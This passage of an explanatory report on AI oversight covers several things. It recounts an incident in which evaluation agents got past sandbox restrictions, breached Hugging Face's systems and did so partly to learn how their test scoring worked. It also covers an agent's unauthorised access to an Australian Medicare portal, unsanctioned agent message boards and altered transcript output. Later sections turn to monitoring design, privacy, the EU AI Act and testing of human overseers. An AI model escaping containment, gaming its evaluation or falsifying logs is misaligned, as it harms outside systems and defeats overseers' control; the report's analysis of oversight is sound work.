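| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had breached its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
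| 19 July | A security alert reported unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence connected OpenAI's agents to the breach | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

The main breach took place from 11 to 13 July, so Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

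In late May, a team read the monitoring record, but what it saw didn't reach the people who would later need it. On 27 June, an alert reached staff who could have responded, but they let the evaluation run. More monitoring software alone would not have fixed either problem. An on-call employee can judge an alert much better if the screen also shows that another team reported the same behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals should have led to a faster response, and it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop a run or approve restarting it.

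However, OpenAI did not monitor these evaluations with the software it uses to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company did use it on many of its most advanced training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says the version now in use would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI also says it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the version behind the estimate includes those improvements, it had an advantage that no monitor could have had in early July. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so it does not provide an independent check on the estimate. A page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the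 run, which the staff who received the June alert did not do.

OpenAI's new rules address that last point. For the most severe alerts, the company expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The technical report adds a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something. The two periods add up to an hour, in which an agent as fast as the pricing agent would take up to 1,200 actions. Such an agent would have taken more than 6,600 in the five and a half hours between the alert of 19 July and the first attempts to stop the evaluation.

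The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. The monitors examine sequences of activity as well as reasoning and single actions, because steps that are harmless alone can be harmful together, as when an agent reads a private file and then opens a web page. Some research has resumed under the new controls.

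### Missing monitoring and failed containment

Containment limits what a system can reach, while monitoring lets people see what it is doing. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep agents off the internet and, in most cases, away from one another, but previously unknown software flaws let the agents get past those restrictions. Software that read the agents' reasoning would not have fixed the flaws, but perfect restrictions would have protected Hugging Face even if nobody had been watching.

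| | Containment holds | Containment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring works | Attempts fail, and staff learn of them | Harm can begin, but staff have a chance to stop it |
| Monitoring is missing | Attempts fail, and nobody learns of them | Harm can continue until an outsider notices |

When containment holds, no harm occurs with or without monitoring, so the two cases are easy to confuse. Without monitoring, though, the developer doesn't know that an agent has tried 50 ways out and that the 51st might work. After a breach, developers need to ask separately why the restrictions failed and why nobody stopped the agents, because an answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to both.

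A single failure can also damage both protections. According to Axios, the secrets exposed inside OpenAI in July included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Monitoring is more dependable if it runs on systems that the monitored agents can't reach. OpenAI similarly calls for independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks in its technical report.

### Eighty-nine days to reach a responder

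On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching public medical spending, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). The defence minister said the portal held aggregated data and no patients' medical histories, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

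OpenAI found the access in mid-August, when it went back over earlier training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based largely on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, gives the dates that followed. Taking mid-August as the 15th, the delay breaks down like this:

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
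|---|---|---|
| The agent accesses the files | 18 June | |
| OpenAI finds the access in its records | About 15 August | 58 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 26 |
| Someone at the agency reads the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 15 September | 4 |

The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, which accounts for one of the 89 days of delay. A record of the access existed, but nobody was reading it, and more than half of the delay passed before anyone at OpenAI knew about the access.

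The next 26 days had a different cause. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had planned to wait until it could describe the whole incident, and now accepts that it should have shared its early findings. A complete account is more useful for working out what happened, but the owner of an affected system needs to know quickly that something happened so it can close the gap and save its own records. OpenAI could have sent a short first message identifying the server and the date, with details to follow. Services Australia also did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, a week after it had informed the Signals Directorate.

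The portal's owner could have noticed the access without OpenAI's help, so the Australian investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect it. An agent that acts on other people's systems can be monitored through at least two channels, one run by its developer and one by the system's owner, but in June neither led anyone to stop the agent.

### What logs can show afterwards

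Reviewing an agent's records after a breach can help explain it, though it can't undo the damage. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation in which two METR staff and a Redwood researcher contracting with METR worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary with the same title that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The investigators could work out from these why agents had joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the software that scored their tests worked. A list of network connections would have shown the attack but not the agents' reasons for joining it.

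The review was limited by its records, nearly all of which covered 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned message boards in training from May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but those events were outside the scope the investigators had agreed with the company.

Some transcripts also showed command output that differed from what the command had produced. The investigators found these cases easy to spot and saw no sign that agents had managed to alter the original transcripts. Still, a reviewer can fully rely on a log only if the agent can't influence what goes into it. For the pricing agent, the shop's database should record each new price directly instead of copying the agent's report of the change.

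According to The Decoder, METR says that besides reading logs, outside investigators need to interview staff, search training data for similar incidents, and run the models themselves to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. A log shows only what happened once, while running the model again lets investigators test possible causes. For example, an investigator who suspects that an impossible task led an agent to cheat can give the agent a solvable task and see whether the cheating stops.

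### Corrections that seem to go nowhere

The return path, which shows overseers whether their input has any effect, is easy to leave out because a system can work without it. Faas and colleagues followed eight statistics tutors for three months. The software recorded and displayed 159 students' conversations with a learning assistant, and the tutors read some of them and wrote feedback. The channel had nearly everything except a return path, so the tutors, as one of them put it, "don't know whether it helps".

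Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, too many for anyone to follow live. Eight tutors who each review a minimum of five conversations a week for 12 weeks would complete 480 reviews. That would cover about 19% of the interactions, if each interaction was one conversation and no two tutors read the same one.

The lecturer had a good reason for not sending the feedback straight to the assistant, which was to check its quality and likely effects before exposing students to any changes. In week 9 the researchers condensed the tutors' comments so far into new instructions, which mainly told the assistant to explain context briefly and give away less in its hints. At least one tutor noticed the difference. Between the two workshops where the researchers questioned the tutors, ratings of mastery (how well people understand their task and its effects) rose for seven of the eight. The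 new instructions may not be the reason, because the researchers introduced several other features in the same week. In the final workshop the tutors still couldn't tell whether their comments led to lasting improvements.

People without a feedback channel may improvise one. The new interface let tutors send messages to students, and some tutors used it to correct the assistant's mistakes directly. One tutor used it to write feedback for the assistant, although the feature wasn't meant for that. The students couldn't reply, so the tutors still couldn't see what effect they had.

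A better interface could have attached a result to each comment, such as "Included in the update of 3 June. Hints that gave away the answer fell from 30 a week to 8." In the grading workshops, participants designed screens that would immediately show an overseer how a change to the marking scheme shifted all the marks. For the learning assistant, somebody would also have had to decide what counted as an improvement. Tutors gave contradictory feedback because nobody had settled how the assistant ought to behave. One noticed that he had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues rightly leave this decision to the teaching team or the provider, since an interface can only display a standard that people have already chosen.

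The tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, and the study can't show whether the lack of a return path made them miss more errors. But they mentioned the oversight task less and less in their weekly meetings, which fits the worry that people stop trying when their work seems to have no effect.

### The cost to privacy

Monitoring an assistant usually means reading what people write to it. The students in the study knew from the start that tutors would review their conversations. They could opt out, and the tutors saw no names. Even without a name, a conversation can identify someone who mentions a job, an illness or a family quarrel. Faas and colleagues point out that the closer connection to students that the tutors wanted also makes individual students more visible to them.

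Privacy is a serious objection to some kinds of monitoring but a weak one to others. The pricing agent's log contains no personal information. The evaluations in the Hugging Face incident used tasks from a test set, so customers' privacy was no reason to leave them unmonitored. But the log of an assistant that reads someone's medical letters would be as sensitive as the letters, and would give thieves a second place to find the same information.

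Designers can reduce the loss of privacy at each link. The software can record that an agent sent an email to an outside address but leave out the text. An automated check can also read everything first and pass on only what looks wrong. With the better of the two detectors in the refund example, the employee would open about 195 of every 100,000 records, or 0.2%. About half of those would be harmless, so some customers would lose privacy even though nothing was wrong, and software would still have read the records the employee never opened.

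These protections also hide some errors. A log without text can't show that a learning assistant taught a student the wrong formula. Deleting logs early protects the people whose messages are in them, but it can also destroy evidence. OpenAI found the Medicare access about 58 days after it happened, so a rule that deleted every record after 30 days would have erased the evidence before anyone looked for it. One compromise is to delete the text of conversations early but set a much longer retention period for the list of external systems an agent contacted.

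Leaving out an official way to share conversations doesn't guarantee privacy. Tutors were already passing anonymised conversations around in private channels before the interface let them share conversations with one another. An official feature at least lets the university set rules about who sees what and check whether people follow them.

### Channels that nobody reads

A company can truthfully say that it records everything an agent does even if nobody reads the records. Critics argue that unread logs are worse than none, because managers and customers believe somebody is watching and take fewer precautions.

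The criticism is right that an unread log gives false comfort, but it doesn't show that the company would be better off without one. Nobody stopped the Medicare access in June, but the records allowed OpenAI to find it in August and tell the people affected. Without them, Australia might still not know about it. An unread log should count as a means of investigation, not oversight, because it can't stop an agent while it is acting.

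A company can avoid misleading people by saying who reads its logs and when, as well as what it logs. "An employee reads flagged actions within an hour on weekdays, and nobody reads them at weekends" is less impressive than "We log all agent activity", but it is much more useful, because a customer who knows this can switch the agent off on Friday evening.

The software can also act when nobody reads an alert. OpenAI is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages don't answer within a short time. For the pricing agent, the shop could stop all further price changes if nobody has opened a serious alert after ten minutes. The agent would take at most 200 more actions, and the existing prices would stay until morning. Stopping the changes would lose the shop some sales whenever the alert was false. It wouldn't correct a wrong price already on the website, so the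 software should also restore the last price a person approved.

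## How interface requirements are set and tested

Regulators and customers need a way to check a company's claim that its staff can oversee an AI system. The EU AI Act sets requirements for the interfaces of "high-risk" systems but leaves open how to test those interfaces. Makers of medical devices have long tested interfaces on their intended users, and some of these methods can be used to test the interfaces of AI systems.

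### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use it. A company that buys a system to screen job applications is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 13* covers what the provider must tell the deployer. The instructions for use must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. A provider that knows its screening system misreads scanned CVs must therefore disclose this as well as the system's average accuracy.

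Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The left column below summarises the abilities listed in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The right column shows how someone could test each ability and isn't part of the law.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What a test could check |
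|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it | Can people predict where it fails, and do they notice when it does? |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Do they reject wrong outputs that look convincing? |
| Interpret the output correctly | Do they know what a score or warning means? |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Can they change a result, and do they change the wrong ones? |
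| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Does everything stop, without leaving damage behind? |

The requirement about automation bias is the easiest to meet formally. Knowing about a bias doesn't prevent it, so a recruiter can pass a quiz on automation bias and still follow a wrong recommendation the same day.

The requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so they vary with the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

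The European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood before this year's amendments, requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must suspend a system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The three articles fairly directly address an overseer's knowledge and power to act, but they can do much less about the other two conditions for effective oversight, self-control and good intentions.

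### Dates and missing standards

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the original dates in *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, and the European Commission gives the new ones in *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
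|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in products covered by EU safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

An agent that sorts someone's private email probably falls into neither group, so these requirements won't apply to many of the agents people use every day.

The Act's wording is abstract, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues point out in *The European commitment to human-centered technology* that the Act requires information about a system's accuracy and limitations but doesn't specify how detailed it must be or which methods providers can use. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on human oversight and several other subjects. According to the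 Commission's *General FAQ*, such standards can carry a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that a provider that follows them has met the corresponding legal requirements.

The standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. By July 2026 the committee had published a standard on quality management but was still developing the one on human oversight, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August and invited comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The committee must still address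 those comments and agree on a final text, so finishing by the end of 2026 looks ambitious. Companies designing interfaces today have to guess what will meet the final standard.

### What medical-device testing and two European guides offer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with devices such as infusion pumps, which can kill a patient even when they work correctly if a nurse misreads the screen. Its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, recommends that manufacturers first identify the critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Manufacturers should then have people who resemble the real users carry out those tasks with the final design, under realistic conditions and after realistic training. The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users, such as nurses and patients.

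The testers watch for errors and near misses and ask participants afterwards what went wrong, rather than only comparing a success rate with a pass mark. If one nurse in 15 sets a pump to ten times the right dose because the decimal point is hard to see, the manufacturer may have to change the display, even if the other 14 succeed.

This approach needs some adjustment for AI. Testers of a pump mostly look for mistakes people make with a working device. But an overseer's main job is to notice when the AI system is wrong, so the test has to include a system that makes mistakes.

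Spain's AI agency suggests that providers include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs (AESIA, 2025). In its example, a system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin, and the doctor has to notice, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. Deployers would use the mode before launch and in training. The agency's guide isn't legally binding, and its list of 32 items of documentation includes manuals that describe the mode but doesn't explicitly include a record of how people performed in it.

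AESIA also usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system. This seems to contradict Baum and Laux, who argue that effective oversight should be on the loop, where the system runs by default and a person can step in. They disagree partly because AESIA uses "on the loop" to mean reviewing actions after they have happened, when the harm may be hard to reverse. But a company still has to choose between requiring a person's approval for each action and letting a person veto actions, and it could use a forced-error test to find out which arrangement catches more mistakes with its own staff.

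The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, wants outside auditors to examine overseers as well as systems. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests checking how often people follow the system, whether they have enough time, and whether their employer encourages them to challenge it. One such audit found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Like the approval rates for coding agents, this figure means little unless the auditor knows how many of the recommendations were wrong.

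The EDPS also describes Threat Image Projection, which shows security staff fictional threats during real X-ray screening and tells them immediately whether they found each one. AESIA, by contrast, restricts planted errors to test environments because they could cause real errors in live use. Both positions make sense for their own examples, since software can remove a fictional knife from an X-ray image as soon as the screener responds, but a wrong insulin dose could reach a patient. Planting faults in live work is reasonable only if software guarantees that they can't take effect, as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands that never ran.

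### A test from start to finish

Suppose a company's screening system scores job applications and sends rejection emails at 5 p.m. unless a recruiter holds them back. The company wants to know whether its recruiters can oversee the system.

The first step is to list what a recruiter must know and do. They must know that the system misreads scanned CVs, whether it is sending real emails or running in test mode, and when the next emails will go out. They must be able to hold an email, correct a score, pause the system and confirm that it has stopped. If the interface doesn't support one of these, the company can fix that before paying anyone to take part in a test.

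The second step is to write scenarios that mix ordinary applications with planted faults:

- The system reads a scanned CV as showing no work experience. This tests whether recruiters can apply what they know about its limitations.
- The system leaves practice mode by itself and prepares to send real emails. This tests the display of the mode.
- The system lowers the score of everyone who has taken a career break. Each rejection looks reasonable alone, so recruiters can find the fault only by comparing applicants.
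- The pause button stops the scoring but not the emails already in the queue. This tests whether recruiters check the effect of their own actions.

The planted faults should differ from the examples in the training, or the test will mainly measure memory. They should also be rare. People who expect a fault every few minutes watch more closely than people who haven't seen one for a month, so a short test full of faults will make oversight look better than it is.

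The third step is to measure the results. Suppose 15 recruiters use interface A, and another 15 use interface B, which has more warnings. Each group encounters 60 planted faults and 540 cases in which nothing is wrong.

| Measure | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension: questions about the system answered correctly | 80% | 80% |
| Detection: planted faults flagged | 42 of 60 (70%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
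| Median time to detection | 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Correct intervention: faults put right before 5 p.m. | 33 of 60 (55%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Needless intervention: sound cases flagged | 54 of 540 (10%) | 135 of 540 (25%) |

Interface B looks better until the last row. Recruiters flagged more faults with it, but they also flagged many more sound cases. Psychologists separate these two effects with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

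d′ = z(share of faults flagged) − z(share of sound cases flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who flags faulty and sound cases equally often has a d′ of zero. Interface A has a d′ of 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81 (added before rounding), and interface B has a d′ of 1.04 + 0.67 = 1.71. The extra warnings made recruiters more suspicious but no better at telling faulty cases from sound ones. The warnings may still be worthwhile if a missed fault does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

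The time to detection can also mislead. The 40 seconds for interface A covers only the 42 faults that someone noticed, not the 18 that everyone missed. The share of faults noticed before the emails go out is a safer measure. Comparing detection with correct intervention is also useful. With interface A, recruiters noticed nine faults that they didn't correct in time, which suggests a problem with the controls or the training.

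Langer and colleagues report that participants in a research seminar on human oversight proposed further measures, including mental workload and the system's performance with and without an overseer. The comparison matters because people sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. If the company's recruiters do this often enough, they could make the final decisions worse even while catching most of the planted faults.

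The last step is to repeat the test. An update can change where the system makes errors, so the company has to plant faults like those of the new version. It should also run a shorter test after several months without an update, because recruiters' habits can change in that time.

### Freezing the screen

A recruiter may catch a planted fault by luck, or understand the situation well and still miss it. To measure what people know at a particular moment, Mica Endsley developed a freeze-probe method in the 1980s, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. It works in a simulation:

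- The simulation stops at a moment the participant can't predict, and the screens go blank.
- The participant answers a few questions about the situation from memory.
- The tester compares the answers with the simulation's record of what was true at that moment.
- The screens come back, and the participant continues until the next freeze.

The questions cover Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The tester could ask a recruiter whether the system is sending real emails (perception), why the last applicant scored so low (understanding), and what will happen at 5 p.m. if the recruiter does nothing (projection).

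Comparing the levels helps to locate a problem. If 14 of 15 recruiters know that the system is sending real emails, but only 6 know that 30 rejections will go out at 5 p.m., the display shows the mode clearly but not its consequences. A countdown showing the number of emails might help. The tester also has to allow for guessing. People who guess will get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so 8 correct answers out of 15 are no evidence that the display works.

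People's ratings of how well they understand the situation barely correlate with their measured awareness, although the ratings are easier to collect. Calero Valdez and colleagues make a related point about a common questionnaire on how satisfying people find a system's explanations. They argue that it evaluates the system, whereas oversight depends on whether users can perceive, understand and predict how the system processes information.

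Freeze probes interrupt the work, and after the first freeze participants may start memorising what they expect to be asked next. They also test memory, although a recruiter at work can look at the screen. Other researchers leave the display visible and measure how long people take to answer. This is probably a better way to test the interface for an agent with a long log, where the answer is always available but may take minutes to find.

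### What 15 participants can show

Suppose the interface causes one recruiter in ten to miss the switch from practice mode to real emails. The chance that none of 15 participants misses it is 0.9¹⁵, or about 20.6%, so the test has about a 79.4% chance of revealing the problem. That is reasonably good for one problem, but if the interface has five independent problems of this kind, the chance that the test reveals all five is only 0.794⁵, or about 32%.

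Now suppose all 15 recruiters notice the switch. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁵. This chance falls to 5% when p is:

1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

The company can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than about 18% of recruiters would miss the switch, even though none missed it in the test.

| Participants | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 10% of users | Highest plausible failure rate if nobody fails (95% bound) |
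|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 45% |
| 15 | 79% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 10% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 5% |
| 299 | Almost 100% | 1% |

Testing each recruiter on more faults doesn't solve this. Fifteen recruiters who face four faults each produce 60 results, but one inattentive recruiter may miss all four, so these results provide less evidence than one result from each of 60 recruiters.

A small test is therefore more useful for finding faults in an interface than for proving that there are none. This fits the FDA's practice of investigating the cause of each error, because a single failure can reveal a bad display even when the failure rate is very uncertain. If the company needs a failure rate below one in 100, it would have to test 299 recruiters without a failure. It might do better to change the software so that the system can't leave practice mode by itself.

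### Checklists and experiments

This testing costs money. If the 15 recruiters spend three hours each, one round takes 45 hours of their time. Repeating it after each of 12 updates a year would take 540 hours, not counting the time of the people who design and analyse the tests.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the choice between checklists and experiments. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that the system has a stop button and that overseers have received adequate training. This is quick and resembles the way auditors already check other software. But a company could meet every requirement on the list even if its overseers caught no mistakes. A longer checklist doesn't necessarily help, because one could keep adding requirements about skills, working hours or job design indefinitely.

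Experiments show whether people detect and correct errors, but they require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and their results may not transfer to other settings. An interface that works for recruiters may fail for someone who has to stay alert for hours while watching a self-driving car. Some goals are hard to test because people disagree about the right answer. A system can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so testers first have to decide what counts as an unfair rejection.

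Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. It is much better at showing that oversight will fail than that it will work. An auditor can reject a system with no stop button without running an experiment, but the presence of a button doesn't show that anybody will press it in time. A sensible rule would be to use checklists to reject systems and to require at least a small experiment before accepting one whose mistakes could seriously harm people.

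Providers and deployers could also share the cost. The provider can test the basic interface once and supply a set of planted faults, as AESIA proposes, so each deployer only has to run a short test with its own staff. Small companies would benefit most. Langer and colleagues expect them to struggle with vague requirements because they can't afford an AI compliance department. The provider would have to change the faults regularly, or staff would learn to recognise them.

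### The objection that oversight rules excuse bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. He also argued that the policies do harm by giving a false sense of security, letting governments adopt flawed algorithms because a person is nominally in charge, and shifting responsibility from the institutions that chose the algorithm to the employees who operate it.

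The EDPS describes a case that fits this criticism. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but many had too much work, too little training and no clear rules about when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Testing only the override control would not have revealed these problems.

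One reply is that the AI Act doesn't let providers substitute oversight for a good system. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and risk management, and Article 14 treats oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after those requirements are applied. This answers part of the objection, but the EDPS warns that organisations may still test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its mistakes.

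Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system "effectively", so in principle a system that nobody can oversee breaks the law. But enforcing this depends on somebody checking. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and companies could justify whatever they had already built.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. The legal scholar Johann Laux makes similar proposals, which the EDPS summarises as "institutionalised distrust". Organisations would have to justify each system, publish the results when they test their overseers, and answer to courts when people challenge a decision. Critics and defenders of oversight rules therefore largely agree that companies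 and governments should have to show that their oversight works.

Such evidence has to come from conditions close to real work. According to the EDPS, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending and found no tendency among them to follow fair recommendations over unfair ones. Participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A recruiter who reports every unfair rejection in a test may report far fewer at work, when a manager is waiting for the list.

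A failed test should also have consequences. If recruiters still can't spot the penalty for career breaks after a redesign and more training, the company should stop the system from rejecting anyone automatically, or stop using it. Another training course would leave the company with the arrangement Green criticises.
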